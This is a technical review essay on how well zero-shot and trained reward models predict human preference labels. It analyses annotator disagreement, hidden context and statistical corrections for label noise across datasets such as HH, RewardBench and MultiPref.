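This helps explain the oddest result from Dsouza and Kovatchev. They thought it almost certain that the instruction-tuned models had seen the HH data during fine-tuning, yet each tuned model agreed more closely with its pretrained version than with people. The weighted kappa between the two versions was above 0.8, while the kappa between annotators was about 0.4.

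The tuning may have taught the models very little about preferences, or it may have taught them something that perplexity doesn't measure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that post-training mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, such as discourse markers. If so, perplexity would barely change, because it averages over every token in a response, even if the model had gained other abilities from tuning.

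The prompted results also provide little evidence of what larger or better-prompted models could do. The models couldn't reason before answering, because software blocked any output except codes such as "A_2" for "the first response is much better". Dsouza and Kovatchev acknowledge that better prompts, different settings or larger models could improve the results. They also didn't train a preference model on their pairs, so their study shows that these zero-shot rankers did badly but not how much training would have helped.

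A newer prompted judge matches human judgments much more closely on prompts from the same dataset. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers compared a trained assistant's responses with reference responses for 200 cases from the HH test set. They agreed with each other on 78.0 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano agreed with one of them on 75.5 percent and with the other on 75.0 percent.

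The task was easier than it looks, because the two researchers chose the assistant's response 70.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. A ranker that always chose it would score almost as well as GPT-5-nano. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5-nano extensively after pretraining. The result shows that a prompted judge can work well on HH prompts, but not that pretraining is the reason.

Blaming low zero-shot scores on poor elicitation also weakens the argument that pretraining is enough. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the finding that next-token prediction yields a general reward model, but the proof of that finding relies on likelihood to read out the reward. If likelihood is too poor a measure for low scores to count against the models, the proof gives little reason to expect pretraining alone to produce a good judge.

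### Trained and untrained models of the same size

A fairer test compares trained and zero-shot models of the same size, and ideally starts from the same model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs. Three to five annotators had judged most of these pairs, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators clearly disagreed. They tested their reward models on the 2,985 tasks in RewardBench, which their annotators had not labeled, and compared the results with the leaderboard score of the same Llama model when prompted.

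Frick and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to compare the same Llama model, given two different prompts, with Athene-RM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They built a second test from questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. In the table, "untrained" means that the model was not trained specifically as a judge, though it had been through Meta's instruction tuning.

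| Source | Test | Untrained 70B judge | Trained 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RewardBench, overall | 84.0% | 94.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Good response against a bad one | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Great response against a good one | 70.2% | 85.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Safety | 82.8% | 95.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics and code | 86.0% | 98.1% |
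| Frick and colleagues | Chatbot Arena votes | 64.3% or 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Frick and colleagues | Arena votes where the shorter response won | 45.3% | 55.8% |
| Frick and colleagues | Checkable answers | 59% or 63% | 69% |

The overall 10-point gap on RewardBench is far larger than sampling error, and it comes almost entirely from the harder categories. Both models could distinguish good responses from bad ones, but the trained model was much better at distinguishing great responses from good ones, although the untrained model was still right about 70 percent of the time.

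Some of that gap comes from choosing the best of many training recipes. The top recipe, which reached 94.1 percent, started from a model trained on ratings and also used the strength of each preference. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached 91.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version that, like the untrained judge, answered in words by naming the better response. It scored 90.0 percent, 6 points more than the untrained judge. Switching to an ordinary scoring head added only another 1.5 points, so the different readout explains little of this gap.

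It is harder to tell whether those 6 points represent new knowledge. Training on fewer than 7,000 pairs produced them, as one would expect if the labels mostly pointed the model to distinctions it could already make. Fine-tuning can also reduce a judge's bias towards one position, and the researchers trained this version on each pair in both orders.

On the Arena votes, the trained model led by only 1.3 or 2.3 points, depending on the untrained judge's prompt. Noise in the votes lowers both scores and narrows the gap between them, so the difference in skill may be larger. On pairs where people preferred the shorter response, the lead was about 10 points. The untrained judge did worse than guessing on these pairs, which suggests that it relied too heavily on length. Resistance to this bias is one of the trained model's clearer advantages.

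Most other reward models in the comparison scored below the untrained Llama judge. One with 340 billion parameters reached 59.3 percent, slightly less than the 59.8 percent for a rule that always picks the longer response. Training on preferences therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of what Arena visitors will choose.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a larger gap on the same kind of votes. It compares an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the combined judgement of all the strong language models that helped label its training data. The small reward model matched 79.8 percent of the Arena votes, against 75.7 percent for the labelling models combined. The labelling models did better on checkable answers and on JudgeBench, another test of judges. Training seems to keep its advantage on matters of taste, while strong untrained judges have caught up on questions with a correct answer.

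That 79.8 percent is also 13 points higher than Athene-RM's score in 2024. If the two tests used the same pairs, either reward models improved greatly in a year or some of the public votes ended up in the training data. Frick and colleagues call such leakage a very real possibility and say they can collect new votes to replace the old ones. Testing the models on new votes would show which explanation is right.

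The size of any gap also depends on how well the researchers trained their model. In *GRAM* (2025), a new training method raised the RewardBench accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11.0 points over an ordinary reward model with a scoring head, and by 5.1 points over one that answers in words. The choice of training method can therefore matter as much as whether the model is trained at all. The ordinary model that answers in words also beat the one with a scoring head, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found with the 70-billion-parameter model.

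### When the gain fails to carry over

A trained judge can be accurate on one benchmark but poor at predicting people's votes. *S2J* (2025) reports that RISE-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 40,000 preference pairs, scored 88.2 percent on RewardBench but only 59.8 percent on Arena votes, the same accuracy as always choosing the longer response. The most recent claim for training is cautious. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests ways to predict people's preferences between websites, states that a reward model can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge if it has enough training data from the same domain.

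Trained models also keep some of the leanings of the model they started from. *RewardBench 2* compares reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu and finds that each group ranks text from its own model family slightly higher than the other groups do. The pattern remains when the researchers separate the models by training data. The data also has an effect, since reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher than models trained on another dataset did.

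Training on the HH data is the clearest failure. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama-3-70B models trained on this data scored no more than 60 percent on the great-against-good comparisons in RewardBench. Models trained on the cleaner ratings in HelpSteer2 scored above 80 percent. The untrained judge in the table scored 70.2 percent, so training on the HH data may be worse for this task than no preference training. The comparison is inexact because the untrained judge used a slightly newer Llama.

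Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to noise in the labels. Random noise alone is not a convincing explanation, because the HH data has well over 100,000 comparisons and random mistakes tend to cancel out in a set that large. If the workers consistently chose responses that merely looked thorough, their mistakes would be systematic and would not cancel out. A model trained on their labels would learn the same preference and would then be wrong on pairs written to expose it.

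## The view that there is no single preference concept to hold

The debate over pretraining and preference training assumes that people's preferences form a single concept that a model can represent. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that annotators often disagree because they want different things, so neither response in a pair is better for everyone. A single label then records only what one person wanted. A ranker that matches the label may predict what people in general prefer or may just reflect that person's taste, and it may miss the label even when it picks the response most people would choose.

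*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) makes this argument for language data in general. It warns that trying to minimise disagreement and fix datasets is likely to hide how complex a task is.

### Slips, near-ties and differences in taste

A slip is a choice that the annotator would take back on a second look. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH. A user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. A ranker that correctly picks the rejected response is marked wrong.

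A near-tie is a pair with no real difference in quality. Another HH user asks which breed of dog is the smallest. In one response the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it asks what type of dog the user has in mind. Neither helps much, so the label is close to arbitrary. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) even found HH pairs with identical responses.

Differences in taste or values remain no matter how carefully people choose. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words about style and other factors, and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends on the person. Someone who wants a quick answer will choose the short response, while someone who wants help deciding will choose the long one, and both would probably make the same choice next week. The example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang,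 Wang and colleagues, 2024), which offers the most direct evidence that such differences are common.

### How often people want different things

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators, who rated each response separately. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their answers were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

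The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to disagreement in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting, unclear requests and taste in creative writing were also common. One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", to which one model responded by describing itself as a server and another by showing a command prompt. Errors in the responses contributed in only 14 and 24 percent of the samples, respectively. The researchers concluded that individual preferences influence over 75 percent of disagreements.

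Strong conflicts, in which annotators on each side considered their choice significantly better, are much rarer. They occurred in only 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the pairs. A difference in length gives people something to disagree about, but researchers have to ask the same people again to learn whether each person has a settled preference for long or short answers.

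### Asking the same person twice

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated labels to separate stable opinions from slips. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Any other answer is a flip. If a person flips with probability f, two of their answers match when both are primary or both are flips. The rate at which people disagree with themselves, r, therefore gives the flip rate:

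r = 1 − [(1 − f)² + f²] = 2f(1 − f)

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The next step removes the flips from the votes. If a share p of annotators chose one of two options, the estimated share whose primary label is that option is:

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

Suppose six out of ten people call an online comment toxic, and people disagree with themselves 29.1 percent of the time on comments this contested. The flip rate is then 17.6 percent. Correcting for flips raises the majority from 60 percent to about 65 percent (p*), leaving a 35 percent minority that flips can't explain. If the minority share were smaller than the flip rate, the method would set it to zero and attribute all the disagreement to flips.

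Gordon and colleagues estimated separate flip rates for more and less contested items, then scored classifiers against each annotator's primary label instead of the majority vote. Their main test used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with over 100,000 repeated labels. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that always predicted the majority label would score 1.0 on the usual test but 0.73 against primary labels. A real classifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

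The correction made far less difference to tasks with clearer answers. A perfect predictor of the majority was still 99.7 percent accurate at identifying the meaning of a word in context, and 91.1 percent accurate at recognising images. People therefore seem to have stable disagreements about toxicity that they don't have about word meanings. The correction is only partial, though. In a test on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, it closed just 27 percent of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy against those people's most common answers.

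The same reasoning works for preference pairs. Let S be the rate at which people repeat their own choice, and let A* be the rate at which two people's primary choices agree. If flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, then:

2A* − 1 = (2A − 1) / (2S − 1)

Suppose two people agree on 63 percent of pairs and each repeats their own choice 80 percent of the time. The right-hand side is 0.26/0.60, so A* is about 72 percent, and they stably disagree on the other 28 percent. If people repeated their own choices only 63 percent of the time, flips would explain all the disagreement.

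The few measurements of S for preferences are low, which counts against the view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. With 63 percent agreement between people, that rate would make A* about 86 percent, leaving stable disagreement on only 14 percent of pairs. But the 68.0 percent rate has a sampling error of about 11 points in either direction, and it was probably lowered by letting participants answer "about the same".

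Other results also suggest that individuals are inconsistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that one person's answers in two formats matched barely more often than answers from two different people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

But repeated labels can't separate slips from near-ties, because an annotator choosing at random between two equally good responses may also change their answer. Low self-agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean annotators are careless. Measuring the three sources of disagreement separately would require repeated labels, several annotators per pair and an option to call a tie.

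### The HH data and a committee of reward models

The HH data have one label per pair, so researchers can't apply these methods to them directly. Yeh and colleagues instead compared the labels with the choices of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. On 7.11 percent of pairs, no model's choice matched the label, and on another 18.66 percent, only one to three models' choices did. Together, these groups make up over 25 percent of the dataset. The proportion was 39 percent among harmlessness pairs and 21 percent among helpfulness pairs.

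This doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because the committee's models learned from other preference datasets and may share biases. For example, they might all score direct answers above follow-up questions. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match true human preferences.

They therefore also had three people judge 160 of the pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the committee. The annotators could say that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. They agreed with a label more often when more models agreed with it, so the committee provides some information about what people think.

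The researchers identified six causes of unreliable labels from the annotators' notes. The table shows how common each cause was in three kinds of problem case: labels that no model matched and most annotators reversed, pairs in which most annotators considered both responses bad, and pairs from groups where annotators often disagreed.

| Cause | No model agreed | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
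|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criteria | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Annotators might disagree because a question is subjective, such as a request for travel tips where one response recommends shopping and the other a zoo. They might also have different criteria, and so disagree about whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question. Annotators with different thresholds see the same faults but disagree about how serious they are.

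The last column supports the view, since subjective questions and differing standards account for 94 percent of the disagreements between annotators, and mislabelling for only 2 percent. Most of the labels in the first column are mistakes, but even if the 64 percent applied to every label that no model agreed with, these mistakes would make up only about 4.6 percent of the HH data. The other groups could contain more mistakes.

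Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data by reversing the labels that matched no model's prediction and removing many pairs in which both responses were probably bad. A model trained and tested on the original data was 72 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for one trained and tested on the cleaned data. Because the committee also determined the new test labels, this gain partly reflects an easier test. Some of the reversed labels may have been honest minority preferences.

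### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse what happens when a preference model learns from people who want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the question the researchers asked or a momentary lapse.

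They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others. This can differ from the majority preference. Suppose people compare three answers about the wine stain:

- 60 percent prefer blotting to the dry cleaner, and prefer the dry cleaner to wearing a jacket over the stain.
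- 40 percent distrust home remedies. They prefer the dry cleaner to the jacket, and the jacket to blotting.

Blotting beats each of the other answers 60 percent of the time, for an average of 60 percent. The dry cleaner beats blotting 40 percent of the time and the jacket 100 percent of the time, for an average of 70 percent. The preference model therefore gives the dry cleaner the highest score, although 60 percent of people prefer blotting to it. Over the three pairs, the model's accuracy is 66.7 percent, while the highest possible accuracy is 73.3 percent. More data would not close this gap, but it disappears when a prompt has only two responses, because the Borda count and the majority then agree.

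Comparisons also don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, but the information matters greatly to the few who need it. A ranker that favors responses without it would be more accurate, even if including it did more good overall. The researchers prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't determine which response has the higher average value to people. A group's preference therefore depends partly on how one combines its members' preferences, which the labels don't determine.

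To detect hidden context, the researchers trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response, then calculated r², the share of variation in scores that the text explains. A low r² means hidden context has a large effect. With one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of the HH data, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for the two combined.

The drop shows that the method can detect a conflict between two known standards. The values for each half are harder to interpret as evidence about annotators' tastes, because hidden context is defined to include random slips. The values also depend on the version of the method used, and another version gave 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness.

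As Bai and colleagues had found, training on one standard did not carry over to the other. On helpfulness pairs, an ordinary preference model scored 72.6 percent after training on helpfulness labels, 68.2 percent after training on both kinds and 49.5 percent after training on harmlessness labels. The last score is no better than guessing, but that model had been trained to judge harmlessness, so the score doesn't show that it had learned nothing about preferences.

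### Credit for knowing how people split

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer response A. A model that knows this and a model that is almost certain everyone prefers A both pick A, so they get the same accuracy. Log loss can tell them apart. If p is the share of people who prefer A and m is the probability the model gives to A, then:

log loss = −[p log m + (1 − p) log(1 − m)]

A lower loss is better, and the loss is lowest when m equals p. The table uses natural logarithms and compares four invented models on two pairs, one that splits people 55 to 45 and one that splits them 95 to 5.

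| Model | Probability of A, 55–45 pair | Probability of A, 95–5 pair | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both splits | 55% | 95% | 75% | 0.44 |
| Always confident | 95% | 95% | 75% | 0.79 |
| Always unsure | 55% | 55% | 75% | 0.65 |
| Slightly wrong on the close pair | 45% | 95% | 70% | 0.45 |

Three of the models have the same accuracy, although only one correctly predicts how people split on both pairs. The fourth has the lowest accuracy but nearly the best log loss, because it is only slightly wrong about a close pair.

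Log loss can show this even with one label per pair, given enough pairs. If 55 out of 100 similar pairs have the label A and 45 have the label B, the average loss is the same as in the formula. The claim that single labels can't show whether a model understands preferences is therefore too strong. But researchers need several votes to check a model's prediction for a particular pair, and they need repeated labels to learn whether a split comes from mistakes or differences in taste.

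Real models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in how well they identify annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response. On MultiPref, their accuracies were 66.3 and 66.4 percent. The researchers also measured how well each model separated pairs with strong disagreement from pairs with high agreement, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary model scored 0.458 and the other scored 0.615, which is better but still far from reliable.

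Prompted judges have a similar weakness. A judge that could declare ties picked a winner on 73.8 percent of the diverging MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed (73.1 percent). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner on 57.3 percent of diverging pairs, somewhat less often than on pairs where people agreed (64.6 percent). The judge might still be able to predict disagreement, because the prompt didn't ask how people would split. Asking it to estimate the vote would test this better.

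Log loss can favour trained rankers over zero-shot ones because preference training directly minimises it, while a zero-shot ranker's probabilities may be too extreme even when its ranking is good. Before comparing the two, researchers could rescale the zero-shot probabilities on a separate set of pairs.

Gordon and colleagues object to relying on this kind of score because many systems must make a single decision. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up, and neither choice will satisfy everyone, even if the system estimates the split perfectly. This is a good reason to report how many people would agree with a system's decisions, but it doesn't make accuracy a better test of whether a model can predict what different people want.

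### Is there a shared core?

Critics of the view can reply that people agree about many pairs, which can still test for a preference concept. Zhang and colleagues count 61 percent of MultiPref pairs and 76 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs as non-diverging, although some of these are ties or weak preferences. Agreement is especially high when one response is clearly harmful and the other is a refusal. If a ranker did no better than chance on such pairs, differences in taste would be a poor explanation.

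The shared core may be smaller than agreement on harm suggests. The annotators in Yeh and colleagues' study agreed more about harmlessness than helpfulness, but this may be partly because they often agreed that both responses were bad, which doesn't determine a ranking. In MultiPref, safety contributed to disagreement in 16 percent of the diverging pairs that the researchers examined, and differences between two refusals contributed in 20 percent. In one pair, the prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and annotators disagreed about whether the response that rejected the idea was better than the one that listed methods.

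Some disagreements that look like differences in taste may also come from a lack of knowledge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that labels can depart from annotators' true preferences because of knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. Two people who disagree about a technical answer might agree once they learn that it contains an error. Researchers could test this by giving annotators the relevant facts and asking them to choose again.

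Annotators can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that the assertiveness of a response skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived in it.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks scored by prompted judges keep only pairs with high agreement. They found that a judge on one such benchmark always scored compliance above refusal in the contested cases they examined, which penalises developers who choose a more cautious policy. Gordon and colleagues object to filtering because it hides views that users still hold. A benchmark can meet both concerns by scoring pairs separately, using accuracy where people agree and log loss against the vote shares where they don't.

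## How large the gap is once label noise is removed

Label noise pulls every ranker's accuracy towards 50 percent, so it shrinks the measured gap between two rankers. Researchers can correct for this, but the size of the correction depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs, which an agreement rate doesn't show.

### Correcting accuracy for noise

Suppose that every preference pair has one better response, and that each label is right with probability p, whatever the ranker chooses. A ranker that picks the better response with probability t matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is:

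m = tp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Solving for t gives the noise-corrected accuracy:

t = (m − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

In an invented case, the labels are right 75.5 percent of the time, a zero-shot ranker scores 64 percent and a trained preference model scores 72 percent:

zero-shot: (0.64 − 0.245) / 0.51 ≈ 77 percent

trained: (0.72 − 0.245) / 0.51 ≈ 93 percent

Correcting for label noise widens the accuracy gap between the trained model and the zero-shot ranker from 8 points to nearly 16. In the raw scores, the trained model makes 28 mistakes per 100 pairs and the zero-shot ranker makes 36. After the correction, the trained model makes 7 and the zero-shot ranker makes 23, so the trained model makes fewer than a third as many.

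The formula is a special case of one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The general formula uses two rates, the share of right answers marked right and the share of wrong answers marked wrong. Here the label is the imperfect test, and both rates equal p.

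The correction divides both the gap and its sampling error by 2p − 1, so it does not make a doubtful difference any more certain. With p at 75.5 percent, a margin of error of 3 points becomes about 6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that corrected estimates become unstable when this divisor is small, and cites earlier work in which they had larger average errors than the raw figures.

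Researchers seldom know p. If the noise is the same on every pair, p equals the highest accuracy ceiling that the dataset's agreement rate allows. The table applies this to the same two scores.

| Agreement rate (A) | Label accuracy (p) | 64% becomes | 72% becomes | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 99.2% | 17.9 points |
| 63% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 93.1% | 15.7 points |
| 70% | 81.6% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 12.6 points |
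| 75% | 85.4% | 69.8% | 81.1% | 11.3 points |

At 60 percent agreement, a measured score of 73 percent would give a corrected accuracy above 100 percent. Such a result would mean that sampling error had inflated the score or that one of the assumptions was false.

### How the spread of disagreement changes the correction

Suppose that two annotators agree on 63 percent of pairs and a ranker scores 62 percent. If the noise is uniform, the ranker is right about 74 percent of the time:

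(0.62 − 0.245) / 0.51 ≈ 0.74

The same agreement rate is possible if annotators are unanimous on 26 percent of pairs and choose at random on the other 74 percent. Any ranker matches half of the random labels, which contributes 37 points to its score. The other 25 points must come from the unanimous pairs:

(0.62 − 0.37) / 0.26 ≈ 0.96

The ranker is then right on about 96 percent of the pairs in which one response is better. A reader can't tell from the two published figures alone whether it is mediocre or nearly perfect.

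Both results follow from one formula that uses the accuracy ceiling, C, which can lie anywhere from 63 to 75.5 percent at this agreement rate:

2m − 1 = (2t − 1)(2C − 1)

Here t is how often the ranker picks the more popular response on pairs that have one. The correction multiplies a gap by 1/(2C − 1), which is about 2 if the noise is uniform and nearly 4 if it falls entirely on the random pairs.

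Measured scores can narrow the range of possible accuracy ceilings. On HH helpfulness, the trained reward model in Lee and colleagues' experiment matched 76.0 percent of labels, so the ceiling is at least about 76 percent. If crowdworkers agree on at most 75 percent of pairs, the ceiling is also no higher than about 85 percent. The trained model's 6.9-point lead over the prompted PaLM 2 then corresponds to a gap of about 10 to 13 points once label noise is removed.

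That estimate assumes that a ranker does equally well on clear and close pairs, which is unlikely. Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the rest, so the ceiling is 75 percent. A ranker picks the popular response on 95 percent of the clear pairs and 60 percent of the close ones, an average of 77.5 percent. Its measured accuracy is 69 percent, which the formula corrects to 88 percent. This is too high because the ranker does best on the pairs with the cleanest labels.

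Measured accuracy also rises only slightly when a ranker improves on close pairs. If this ranker improved by 10 points on the close half, its overall score would rise by 1 point, compared with 4 points for the same improvement on the clear half. A trained preference model that is better mainly on close pairs will therefore have a small measured lead, even if its real lead is large.

The evidence is against label noise being uniform across pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) prints two pairs from OpenAI's summarisation data, each with 22 votes. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one and were unanimous on the other. Gooding and Mansoor chose these pairs to show the extremes, but if the noise were uniform at the dataset's agreement rate of 72 percent, an 11–11 vote would occur only about once in 3,500 pairs.

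Agreement in that project also varied with the kind of pair. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80 percent of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. Zhang and colleagues also reject the assumption that disagreement is simple noise.

### Mistakes that rankers and labels share

The correction also assumes that a ranker's mistakes are unrelated to mistakes in the labels. That is more plausible for a zero-shot ranker than for a model trained on the same annotators' choices.

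Suppose two rankers each pick the better response on 80 percent of pairs, and 75.5 percent of the labels are right. The zero-shot ranker's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes, so it scores 65.3 percent against them. The trained ranker has picked up some of the annotators' habits, so when it is wrong, the label is also wrong half the time. The trained ranker and the label are then both wrong on 10 percent of pairs and both right on 65.5 percent, so it scores 75.5 percent.

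The formula correctly returns 80 percent for the zero-shot ranker but 100 percent for the trained one. The two rankers are equally good, yet the correction widens the measured gap between them from 10 points to 20.

Fiedler studied the same problem in judges that mark answers as right or wrong. In a simulation, one model was 5 points more accurate than another, and the judge marked the better model's answers more reliably. When this difference in reliability was large, applying the same correction to both models gave a worse estimate than applying none. This also happened with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, a judge's sensitivity and specificity (the rates at which it correctly marks right and wrong answers) summed to 1.38 for one model's answers but only 1.09 for another's. Guessing would give 1. A shared correction ranked the wrong model higher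 with high confidence on these questions.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's reliability separately for each model before comparing the models. For preference pairs, researchers could have a careful panel relabel a random sample, then count how often each ranker's right choices had counted as right under the original labels, and how often its wrong choices had counted as wrong.

The panel's labels would need to be much better than the originals. This may be feasible for summaries, since OpenAI's researchers reached about 95 percent agreement after discussing the comparisons. But discussion can also make people defer to a confident colleague, so agreement may rise more than accuracy.

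Xu and colleagues' method assumes something weaker than full independence, but the trained ranker in the example barely meets that assumption. The method also gives only a lower limit on a model's accuracy.

### Several labels per pair

Collecting several labels for each pair reduces the need to correct for label noise, because researchers can report accuracy separately for unanimous pairs, pairs with a clear majority and close votes. If a ranker's errors come mostly from label noise, its accuracy should be very high on unanimous pairs and fall towards 50 percent on close ones. If it makes many errors on unanimous pairs, noise can't be the main reason.

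In one such test, Zhou and colleagues had three annotators judge a set of responses from *RMB* and kept the comparisons on which all three agreed. GPT-4 first listed features that a good response to the prompt would have, then scored each response against the list. It matched 84.71 percent of the annotators' choices for helpfulness and 97.57 percent for harmlessness. Without the list, it matched 76.01 and 85.64 percent. Claude 3 Opus, using the same two steps, matched 85.35 and 87.10 percent.

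GPT-4's agreement with human annotators on ordinary *RMB* pairs was lower, but those figures come from a different sample, so the difference does not measure label noise. The test also did not include a trained preference model. It does show that elicitation matters even where the labels are relatively clean, since listing features first added about 9 points for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness.

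If the annotators again worked from features that language models had proposed, some of the agreement may come from that, because people who use a model's criteria tend to reach the same judgments as the model.

Unanimity among three people is also weaker evidence than it looks. Three people choosing at random will all agree a quarter of the time, because the second and third each have an even chance of matching the first. The table shows how this affects a consensus subset when two annotators agree on 63 percent of pairs. "Clear or random" means annotators are always unanimous on 26 percent of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

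| Annotators, all agreeing | Pairs kept, uniform noise | Best possible accuracy | Pairs kept, clear or random | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.5% | 96.7% | 44.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 98.9% | 35.3% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 24.6% | 99.6% | 30.6% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 6.0% | Nearly 100% | 26.1% | 99.7% |

If some pairs are clear and annotators label the rest at random, over 40 percent of the "consensus" pairs from three annotators are random labels that happened to match. This makes GPT-4's 84.71 percent accuracy on helpfulness hard to interpret. The annotators agreed on 70 percent of helpfulness pairs in a separate sample. If that rate applies here, the best possible accuracy under uniform noise is 98.9 percent, which would mean GPT-4 made many real mistakes. If pairs are instead either clear or random, the best possible accuracy is 86.4 percent, and GPT-4 came close to it.

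The harmlessness result is easier to interpret. At 86 percent agreement, the clear-or-random pattern would limit any ranker to about 95.6 percent accuracy, and GPT-4 scored higher. GPT-4 made few mistakes on these pairs by either standard.

The 500 harmlessness pairs that Kundu and colleagues used are somewhat less prone to label noise, because four crowdworkers had to agree, and four random votes match only one time in eight. Larger panels are better still. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and were unanimous on about a quarter of the turns. A model judge performed much better on turns where people agreed more. On the unanimous turns, its agreement with people was 0.93 for two-way labels but only 0.63 on a rating scale, so human disagreement can't explain all its errors on the scale.

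Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy by level of agreement, alongside two reference figures. For their design preferences, these are 74.1 percent, the accuracy of a single rater, and 76.7 percent, the accuracy of a ranker that is right whenever the five raters have a clear majority and guesses when they are split. They treat a score above 78 percent as a likely sign of leaked or misaligned labels, but such a score is not proof, because a good model may predict which way a closely divided panel leans.

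Researchers can also keep every pair and estimate how reliable each annotator is. *STABLEVAL* (2026) does this, but it requires enough labels per item and assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the right answer is known. It would fit the HH data poorly, because each pair has only one label and many workers probably share labeling habits.

### Why consensus pairs are easier

Annotators agree more often when one response is obviously better, and rankers are also more accurate on those pairs. A high score on pairs where annotators agree therefore reflects both cleaner labels and easier pairs. It doesn't show how accurate the ranker would be on all pairs with noise-free labels.

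Filtering for annotator agreement can also hide the gap between zero-shot and trained accuracy. In the RewardBench comparison by Wang and colleagues, the trained judge had almost no lead when a good response was paired with a bad one, but a large lead when a great response was paired with a good one. A consensus subset made up mostly of good-versus-bad pairs would make preference training look almost useless.

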